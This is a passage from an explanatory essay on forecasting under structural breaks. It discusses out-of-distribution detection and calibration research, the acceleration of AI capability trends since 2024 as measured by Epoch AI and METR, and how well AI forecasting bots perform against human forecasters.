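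The method needs several networks and a large batch of new cases, and it estimates the average accuracy without showing which answers are wrong. A forecaster with one question about one government could not use it, but a lender with thousands of new applicants might be able to use something similar before any loans came due.

### When familiar-looking inputs follow a new rule

None of these signals can detect concept shift, in which the correct answer changes for the same input. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of goods into those that may be imported and those that may not, and the government then bans one more product. The photographs look the same as before, so the networks' probabilities and their rate of agreement don't change, but every answer about the banned product is now wrong. Somebody has to check some outcomes or read the new law to discover this. Baek and colleagues accept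 that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift without further assumptions.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection, also has limits. Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) that, in general, no single algorithm can get as close as desired to the best available detector for every kind of unfamiliar data, however much familiar data it learns from.

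Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar cases is one reason a detector can't always be learned from training data. For example, a sensor reading between 0.9 and 1.0 might come from either kind of object. The best detector accepts such readings if most come from familiar objects and rejects them if most come from unfamiliar ones. The training data contain only familiar objects, so they are the same in both situations, and collecting more won't show which detector is better.

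Detection can be impossible to learn even without overlap. The standard fully connected networks that Fang and colleagues studied can learn it in every non-overlapping case only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition in principle, but there are so many possible images that this helps little in practice. For narrower problems, the theory supports detection when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style, as a page of text differs from a photograph of a cat.

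Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning, which doesn't require one guarantee to cover every case equally. The theory therefore doesn't rule out useful detectors, but a developer needs some idea of what the unfamiliar cases will look like.

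### Detectors that answer a different question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) made a more practical objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Many detectors measure whether a classifier is unsure which label to choose. Others measure how far an image lies from the training images in terms of the features the classifier has learned. Neither directly measures whether the image comes from a different source. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may have learned only the features that separate the two, so it could confidently label an aeroplane that shares some of those features as a cat or a dog.

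Researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped heavily. A feature-based detector rated a random dog image as more unusual than a random image from the trained classes only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Detectors based on uncertainty also raised false alarms on ordinary ImageNet photographs that contained several objects, because more than one label was reasonable.

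Detectors based on the scores or probabilities of 14 ImageNet models missed, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images when set to accept 95% of familiar ones. If 50 images in 1,000 are unfamiliar, such a detector catches fewer than 20 of them and wrongly flags about 48 familiar images. Fewer than 30% of its warnings are right, even though it flags only 5% of familiar images.

Li and colleagues argue that ensembles don't solve the problem, because disagreement among an ensemble's models should vanish as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar images can still appear. In their test of a related method, detection of unfamiliar images did get worse as the training set grew. But the argument assumes that enough familiar data will determine every part of the model. If a network is very flexible, training it on any number of cats and dogs might still leave many possible ways for it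 to classify aeroplanes, and some disagreement would then remain.

Detection improved only slowly as models got larger. Even with features from the largest model tested, which was trained on images from across the internet, any detector would have an error rate above 5% on a difficult test. Training a network to give low confidence on a collection of odd images improved detection of most new classes, but it cut accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than ten percentage points.

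That loss of accuracy matters because a change in the inputs is not always a reason to distrust the answer. A classifier that correctly labels a cartoon cat doesn't need to flag the image as unusual. The objection is therefore most serious for someone who needs to recognise a new kind of object. A forecaster usually wants to know whether the forecast is likely to be wrong, and a model's uncertainty can help somewhat with that even if it detects new data poorly.

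### Newer models and the 2019 results

The 2019 warning about temperature scaling still holds for newer models. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that temperature scaling greatly improved calibration on familiar ImageNet photographs but could worsen it on badly altered ones. For one model, EVA, it raised the calibration error by 1.8 percentage points at the second-highest strength of alteration and by 3.4 points at the highest. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of models for satellite images, temperature scaling made almost no difference under simulated cloud. The average calibration error for models trained on satellite data went from 40.0 to 40.3 points.

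For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic changes in the data, such as X-rays from a different scanner. Ensembles of three models were better calibrated than single models, whichever correction the researchers used. Models that started from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images, were also better calibrated than those trained from scratch. Ensembles of models that started from a foundation model gave the best results. Applying temperature scaling to each model before averaging worked better on changed data than applying it afterwards, though it often made calibration worse on unchanged data.

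Some newer models are exceptions to another conclusion from 2019, that calibration gets worse as the shift grows whatever the method. Hekler and colleagues found that three newer models were underconfident on familiar ImageNet photographs and that the models' calibration error fell as image quality got worse. On a new set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet, the error fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer models and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for older ones.

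This improvement came partly from two errors cancelling out. Suppose a model is underconfident on clear photographs, with 75% confidence and 85% accuracy. If blur lowers its confidence to 64% and its accuracy to 65%, the calibration error falls from 10 points to 1, even though confidence fell only about half as far as accuracy. When Hekler and colleagues adapted the newer models to photographs of skin lesions, calibration again got worse with stronger alterations. They suggest that the good results on ImageNet came from training on huge numbers of similar images. A developer who moves a model to a specialised field should therefore retest its calibration.

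Large models that handle text, images and sound together have similar weaknesses. In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 of them on 273 questions and damaged the evidence, for instance by deleting words, adding visual noise or muting part of the sound. The damage reduced the models' accuracy and made their confidence ratings less reliable. It also made different models fail on the same questions. The number of questions that at least ten models failed on rose from 17 with clean evidence to 122 under the most harmful combination of damage to text, images and sound.

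Some of those shared failures were unavoidable. In a check of the most heavily damaged examples, the original answer was no longer defensible for about 15%, and people's accuracy fell to 76%. Models that fail on the same question may also choose different wrong answers. Still, a developer can't assume that a backup model will work where the first one fails.

Many of these large models report their confidence in words, which may leave out information in their internal probabilities. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared the two measures for the same answers about degraded images and found that the internal probabilities predicted errors better. The study covered only two small models, so the gap may differ in larger ones.

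### New kinds of familiar things

A forecaster's reference class often fails because a new kind of case looks like an ordinary member of it, which makes the change harder to see than blur or fog in an image. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) tested a similar problem in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*. They trained networks to recognise broad categories from some of their subtypes, then showed them other subtypes. For example, a network might learn "vehicle" from cars and aeroplanes and then have to classify a ship.

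In Su and colleagues' largest test, a standard network's accuracy fell from 91% on subtypes it had seen to 61% on new ones, but its average confidence fell only from 93% to 82%. For comparison, they visibly damaged images of the familiar subtypes until accuracy had fallen by the same amount. Across four datasets, accuracy fell by an average of about 28 points, but confidence fell by an average of only 17.3 points for the damaged images and 9.9 points for the new subtypes.

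Common detectors rarely flagged the new subtypes. With a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar images, the highest-probability method flagged 12% to 16% of images of new subtypes on three datasets and only 6% on the fourth. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet reduced the extra calibration error on new subtypes from 19.2 to 12.8 points. Su and colleagues did not test the largest current models, which were trained on far more kinds of object and may do better.

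Networks were less overconfident about categories they had learned from many subtypes. They stayed well calibrated on dogs, which had 117 subtypes in the training data, and did worst on categories with few subtypes. Variety seemed to help even without more images. When Su and colleagues raised the number of subtypes in each category from one to four while keeping the number of images per category fixed, the extra calibration error on new subtypes fell from 31 to 23 points.

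The same may be true of base rates, though these experiments covered only images. Thirty past cases of a single kind may be a worse guide to a new kind than thirty varied ones, even if both sets give the same rate. Before any new outcomes are known, a forecaster can count the kinds of case in the reference class and check whether the rate was similar in each.

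## AI progress since 2024: recognising a faster trend

AI began to improve faster in 2024, and forecasters had to decide whether the new pace would last. Most expected at least part of the speed-up to fade, and their forecasts for 2025 and 2026 were usually too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

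### Forecasts and outcomes

The table gives some of the forecasts Todd collected. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. METR, a research organisation, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
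|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
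| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd made his two test-score forecasts in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most others who answered the same questions. Some of his other forecasts did better. His forecast of a six-hour 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 looked about right in October, while his revenue forecast of $225 billion may prove too high.

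The largest errors concerned famous mathematics problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. (A US foundation offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000.) A year later, Tetlock and Karger (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median member of a panel of 339 experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Spread evenly, that is about 6% a year. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year.

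According to Todd, AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. If the Navier–Stokes solution holds up, the 5% forecast has a Brier score of 0.90, and Todd's own forecast of a 7% chance by December 2027 scores 0.86. He had thought there might be a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

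### A break in April 2024

Individual tests are poor at showing long-run trends, because most models fail a new test and within a few years most models pass it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who assume that a model's score on a test is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

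C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Two models that took different tests can still be compared through other models that took both. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests.

To look for a break, Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record on the index. It then compared a single straight line with two straight segments that meet at a break date. Of 5,000 possible break dates, 8 April 2024 fitted best. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards, about 1.85 times as fast.

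Seventeen points leave a lot of uncertainty. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The bent line had a lower, and so better, BIC than the straight line (47.0 against 50.4), as it did in about 80% of resampled datasets. Resampling shows whether the result depends on a few models, but not how often a steady trend would seem to bend by chance, which Hansen's bootstrap tested for US GDP growth.

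The estimated break also comes before its suggested cause. Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, but OpenAI released the first of these on 12 September 2024, after the end of the interval estimated for the break. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the two segments of the fitted line have to meet, so the line can't show a sudden jump. If the index jumped by three points in September and then rose at the new rate, the best-fitting bend would come in early April. In Epoch AI's data, the first reasoning models raised the record by about four points on the day of their release.

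### Eight curves tested on later data

A curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves by how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. The researchers fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured its average error over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

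The comparison covered four measures of progress: the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and a coding test called WeirdML V2. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the comparison supports a speed-up but doesn't establish its exact rate.

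A single straight line best predicted results on WeirdML V2. That test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training models for those conditions. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real break in the trend could have gone undetected.

Epoch AI's explanation for the difference is that the three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. Both suit reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, because a computer can check the answers. Several other changes came within the same few months, including more computing power for each answer, so the data can't isolate the effect of any one change.

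Testing a curve on later data guards against fitting noise, but not against hindsight in choosing which curves to try. Nobody would have fitted a separate trend to reasoning models before September 2024, because there were none. Once they appeared, they were recognisably a new kind of model, so a forecaster could have treated them as a narrower reference class, although it had only a few members.

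### Three months in a simulation, more than a year in practice

Ho and colleagues tested how soon their method could detect a doubling in the speed of progress. They generated artificial test scores for models whose capabilities suddenly began to improve faster, then fitted a bent line to the frontier models and checked whether the slope had risen by more than a set factor. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling within two to three months if all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which roughly quadrupled when noise rose from half to four times the baseline level.

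The method was fast but often raised false alarms. When the artificial data contained no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has doubled in speed, and the method would catch 90% of real doublings, an alarm raises that probability to only 0.18/(0.18 + 0.304) = 37%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to decide what to investigate further.

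In real data, the analysis found a break in April 2024, when progress accelerated by a factor of 1.95, just under the preset threshold of two. Its rule would not have raised an alarm, even with data from more than a year after the break.

METR published the first hint of a faster trend in March 2025. The AI time horizons it measured had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but possibly every four months in 2024. In August, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days in 2025, down from about 210 historically. He concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than before, "but not much faster". Firmer evidence arrived around the start of 2026, some 20 months after the estimated break and 15 months after the first reasoning model.

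Even then, people disagreed about whether the faster growth would last. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an essay on METR's new figures, put growth in time horizons at ten times a year, up from three times before 2024, but still forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

Recognition took longer than in the simulation partly because Ho and colleagues did not publish their method until 2025, and because the simulation makes every score available at once. There were also only seventeen new records in four years, or about one every three months, so a forecaster who waited three months after the break might have had a single new data point.

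The measurements also improved. METR's first set of tasks had too few long ones to test the newest models properly. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revised set cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, while the estimate for the whole period hardly changed. The faster rate was already just within the old estimate's interval of 129 to 211 days.

### The plateau hypothesis

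In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted the time horizons of 15 frontier models with an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The curve's midpoint, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025. The average squared error was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential.

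That comparison favours the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues partly acknowledge. They measured errors in minutes, whereas METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. An error of 20% is 32 minutes for a model with a horizon of 160 minutes but one minute for a model with a horizon of five minutes, so the score depends almost entirely on the last few models. They also tested each curve on the same data they had used to fit it.

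An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the midpoint. Frontier models had horizons of roughly 100 minutes at the curve's midpoint in June 2025, which implies a ceiling of a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released five days after the last model in the data, had an estimated horizon of 4.8 hours, though the interval ran from about two hours to 20. Models had therefore probably passed the ceiling by the time the paper came out.

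Their main argument, which is harder to dismiss, used a second model in which the horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. In that model, the first curve passed its midpoint in November 2024 and the second was due to pass its midpoint in June 2026. When several technologies multiply one another's effects, and each starts improving quickly as the last one levels off, the result can look exponential for years. Anyone who extends the trend is then assuming that another breakthrough will arrive in time.

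The two forecasts were nearly identical until about July 2026, so only later results can distinguish between them. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's finding that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These results rule out the simple S-curve and count against the second model, although four months is a short test. Ge and colleagues also allowed that a new breakthrough could restore fast growth, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. To refute their model, a forecaster would therefore need to know whether a breakthrough had caused the fast growth.

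### Objections to the measuring scales

Some critics accept the numbers but doubt that they measure speed. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that test scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. If three models released at equal intervals score 1, 2 and 4, progress is accelerating on the original scale and steady on a logarithmic one. The ranking is the same on both, so it can't be used to choose between them. This is a good reason not to treat "1.85 times as fast" as a fact about intelligence in general. But it doesn't excuse the missed forecasts, because the forecasters were predicting scores on a scale they knew in advance.

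Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested METR's scale directly with results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. A tenfold increase in task length from 3 to 30 minutes therefore adds much less difficulty than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

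Doublings are easier to achieve at short horizons, which weakens the early evidence for a break and strengthens the later evidence. The best horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2024 to 39 minutes that December, mostly within the easier range. Someone who saw a new trend in those figures at the time could have been misled by the scale. The scale can't explain the growth since then, because it occurred where each doubling is harder.

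METR's estimates of how long people need for each task are also uncertain, because they come from a small number of attempts and sometimes from a guess. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for this. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain, and one plausible kind of error would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all tasks equally moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The doubling time would be wrong if METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

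AI's performance on real work may follow a different trend from its test scores, which is the most serious objection for anyone forecasting the effects of AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from test scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

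The evidence for a faster trend is much stronger on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes METR's November results, in which models designed new AI evaluations that researchers judged useless and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did, however, find improvement on tasks that are hard to score. A forecaster should extend the faster trend for a mathematics test but be more cautious about, say, how soon AI will run a research project alone.

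### Why good forecasters were slow

Todd explains that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would continue or revert to the old one, so his forecasts were often halfway between them. For example, the best time horizon measured by METR was about one hour in March 2025. Doubling every seven months would take it to 8 hours by the end of 2026, while doubling every four months would take it to 38 hours. A forecast halfway between them on a logarithmic scale would be about 17 hours, less than half of what the faster trend implies.

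Averaging the two trends was still reasonable for someone who thought them equally likely, but keeping the weights at 50% as evidence came in would be a mistake. Suppose a new model's horizon typically differs from the trend by a factor of 1.5. If a model released after six months is exactly on the four-month trend, the probability of that trend should rise from 50% to only about 65%, because the two lines are still close together. If the forecaster instead waits a year before checking the newest model, and it is also on the four-month trend, the probability should rise to about 92%. By this estimate, the uncertainty Todd describes was justified in March 2025 but much less so by the end of the year, when he says he corrected it.

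Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a similar compromise. In January 2026 the best horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She suspected that the recent trend was faster, so she raised her median forecast to 24 hours. METR's revised doubling time of 131 days, published later that month, would have given about 42 hours. On a logarithmic scale, her forecast was about a quarter of the way from the slow trend to the fast one.

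By March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecasts much too conservative. The estimate's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had almost run out of tasks hard enough to test the model. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median, but it comes from harder tasks and may not be comparable. Her January forecast may not have been as bad as she thought in March.

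Todd also blames a mistake about how test scores reflect progress. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Under Epoch AI's formula, a model that improves steadily might score 5%, 12%, 28%, 51% and 74% at six-month intervals. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the first two scores would expect 33% at the end, far below 74%, even though the underlying rate of improvement had not changed.

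This mistake can't explain all of the error on FrontierMath. Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. Even when the scores are converted with the formula, progress from the end of 2025 to September 2026 was three or four times as fast as he had expected between those dates. He also admits he gave too little weight to the chance of further acceleration.

Nardo (2026) notes in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the forecasters who did best took straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. She doubts that their advantage will last, because the course of AI now depends more on politics and the economy, which these forecasters have a weaker record of predicting. Their success rate on test scores is another base rate that may not apply to new questions.

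### Whether the forecasters failed

Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, although both do very well on most other subjects. But some of the experts he consulted disagree that there is a problem.

There is a reasonable case for their view. Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, so one solved problem can't show that 5% was a bad forecast. Faster progress caused most of the other misses, so they are not independent evidence. By the formula used for the yield curve, 20 questions with outcomes correlated at 0.5 carry about as much information as two independent ones. Forecasters who saw a 25% chance of a lasting speed-up could have been well calibrated and still have missed on nearly every question at once.

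Lists of failures also leave out forecasts that were about right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for that year's test scores were mostly close. The main exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Most forecasters have also been right so far to expect little effect on GDP and employment. Some forecasts overestimated progress. *2025 in AI predictions* records one that gave a 60% chance that a family of OpenAI models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, which did not happen.

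Forecasters repeatedly underestimated progress, which is harder to excuse. By the end of 2025, scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro had already passed forecasts made that August for the end of 2026, and Todd's forecasts were higher than most. On Cybench, some forecasters had not extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores. Forecasters could have avoided those errors with information available at the time. The Millennium Prize forecast is much weaker evidence of a mistake, because forecasters had no earlier series of solved prize problems to extend.

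A forecaster can test for this kind of bias by recording the direction of each error, as the researchers did in the wine experiment. The bias is harder to detect in AI forecasts, because many cover a year or more and their outcomes share a cause, but several years of underestimating progress would justify moving further towards the faster trend.

### A possible second speed-up

Forecasters must now decide again whether the historical rate still applies. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research, an effect that could grow as models improve.

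Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that the capabilities index will keep rising at its rate since the 2024 break, 15.5 points a year, and a 60% chance that it will now rise twice as fast, at 31. The average is about 25 points. If either rate holds, that forecast will be wrong by at least six points after a year, so publishing both rates with their probabilities would be more useful. The forecaster could then update the 60% as new models appear, without having to work out how much of a speed-up was included in the original 25.

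## AI forecasters on unusual questions

Some of the forecasters who underestimated AI progress were themselves AI systems. By late 2026, the best of these systems had roughly caught up with the best people on ordinary tournament questions. It is much less clear how well they do when a base rate stops applying, because tournaments contain few such questions and they barely affect average scores.

### How an AI forecaster works

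An AI forecaster is usually a general-purpose language model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, inside a program that takes it through a long research process. Alexander (2026) calls this program a scaffold in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The scaffold supplies prompts, tools, and advice on when to split up the work.

Metaculus enters simple bots in its own tournaments. Each one searches the internet, gives the results to a language model with a prompt of about 30 lines, and combines five forecasts. The model has to give the outcome if nothing changes, then describe one scenario leading to "no" and one leading to "yes". It also has to give extra weight to the status quo, because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is usually good advice. In the spring 2026 tournament, 67% of the yes/no questions had the answer "no", which often means that nothing changed. But the same instruction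 could make a bot slower to abandon a base rate that no longer applies.

The best systems do more research. One from the company Cassi AI breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on each, and filters the results by date and relevance. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final answer.

De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, argues that the main advantage of AI forecasters is speed. They can do a week's research in half an hour, so they can support almost every part of a forecast with historical base rates, where a person would have to rely on judgement. He works with Preseen, which makes one of these systems, but he also lists their weaknesses, including overconfidence and missed connections. A forecaster that relies more on explicit base rates also depends more on the old cases still being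 relevant.

### Where AI forecasters stand

FutureEval, a series of tournaments run by Metaculus, compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters, or Pros, who have excellent records on the site. On a yes/no question where the answer is "yes", the bots score

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability).

If the bots gave an event a 50% chance, the Pros gave it 60%, and it happened, the bots score −18. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

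| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the latest difference between Pros and bots is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot that summer.

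ForecastBench, another ongoing test, compares AI systems with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It planned to collect new predictions from them in autumn 2026.

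Half of the ForecastBench comparison uses "dataset" questions, generated automatically from series such as share prices and counts of conflict events. These test something close to looking up base rates, and the institute acknowledges that language models may have an advantage on them. The other half uses "market" questions from prediction platforms, where the institute says forecasters often have to judge novel, one-off events. Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions too.

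But market questions are not always unusual. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that they include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Forecasters can answer both largely from sports and climate records. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the argument, but the examples support it.

ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price on market questions, so they could score well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026, and 442 of them had scored worse on these questions than the price they were given. None, including the superforecasters, had beaten the price by more than luck could explain. A system that mostly follows the price will miss a break from historical base rates whenever the market does.

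### Why an average score hides rare breaks

In spring 2026, both the bots and the Pros answered 99 of the FutureEval questions. Suppose that three of these depended on a break from the historical pattern, and that the bots gave the actual outcome a 10% chance while the Pros gave it 30%. The bots would score −110 on each of those three questions. If the two teams did equally well on the other 96, the bots' average across all 99 would be only −3.3. The margin of error that season was 3.6 points, so even a weakness this serious could have been indistinguishable from chance.

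The weakness would also be hard to measure by scoring the breaks separately. If 5% of questions involve a break, a set of 99 contains about five. A forecaster who notices 60% of breaks has a 32% chance of noticing two or fewer of the five, and one who notices only 30% has a 16% chance of noticing three or more. The five might also share a cause, such as an oil shock that affects questions about petrol prices, inflation and interest rates in the same month.

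Short tournaments also leave out slow changes. The spring questions all covered events between January and May 2026, so a bot could do well on them without detecting a trend that takes years to diverge from the old one. Researchers can learn more about breaks from tests that separate different kinds of questions, or that count missed events and false alarms.

### Escalations in 22 countries

In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) tested two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, on 660 questions about armed conflict in 22 countries. Each question asked whether deaths over the next 30 days would exceed 130% of their recent level. The models received only the country's name and the dates. Nemkova also sorted the countries by the number of English-language news articles per conflict event, which ranged from 0.29 for Myanmar to 63.9 for Israel.

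The four most heavily covered countries were Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland. Together they had 120 questions and five escalations, four in Iran and one in Israel in October 2023. GPT-4o answered "no" to every question, so it was right 96% of the time but missed all five escalations.

A simple regression caught all five escalations. It used 11 facts about recent violence, such as the number of deaths and whether they were rising, but not the name of the country. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.227, so it must have raised 22 alarms (5/0.227), 17 of them false. It was right on 86% of the questions, ten percentage points below GPT-4o. Ranking the two by accuracy would therefore favor GPT-4o, which never raised an alarm. The chance of an escalation was 4% across all the questions but 23% when the regression raised an alarm, which would be useful to an aid agency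 that can check alarms cheaply.

The counts below follow from the rates that Nemkova reports, and the numbers of alarms for all countries are approximate.

| Forecaster | Caught, heavily covered countries (of 5) | Alarms there | Caught, all countries (of 132) | Alarms in all countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, name and dates only | 0 | 0 | 68 | 270 |
| GPT-4o with event counts | 3 | 27 | 24 | 150 |
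| Regression | 5 | 22 | 78 | 260 |
| Always answering "yes" | 5 | 120 | 132 | 660 |

GPT-4o seems to have based its answers mostly on each country's reputation. It answered "yes" to all 30 questions about Haiti and "no" to all 30 about Ethiopia, although escalations were almost equally common in the two countries (12 and 11). A fixed answer for each country is a crude base rate and can't show when conditions there have changed.

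The comparison was unfair, however, because the language models were given only the country and the date, which offer little basis for telling one month from another, while the regression had data on the previous 30 days. In a second test, Nemkova gave the models counts of conflict events for three earlier months. GPT-4o then caught three of the five escalations in the heavily covered countries but far fewer elsewhere. The counts still ended before the 30 days that the regression used, and they left out deaths. The results show that GPT-4o handled the counts badly, but not that it would have failed with the regression's data.

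Five escalations is also a small sample. A method that catches only 55% of escalations would still catch all five about one time in 20. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the leading bots in 2026 use much newer models and search the web, so they may not make the same mistake.

### Confidence and news in newer models

Newer models, like the image classifiers, have also been overconfident when they had to forecast without research. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the text of 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. All the questions closed after the models' training data ended. When the models were more than 90% confident, they were wrong between 15% and 32% of the time, depending on the model.

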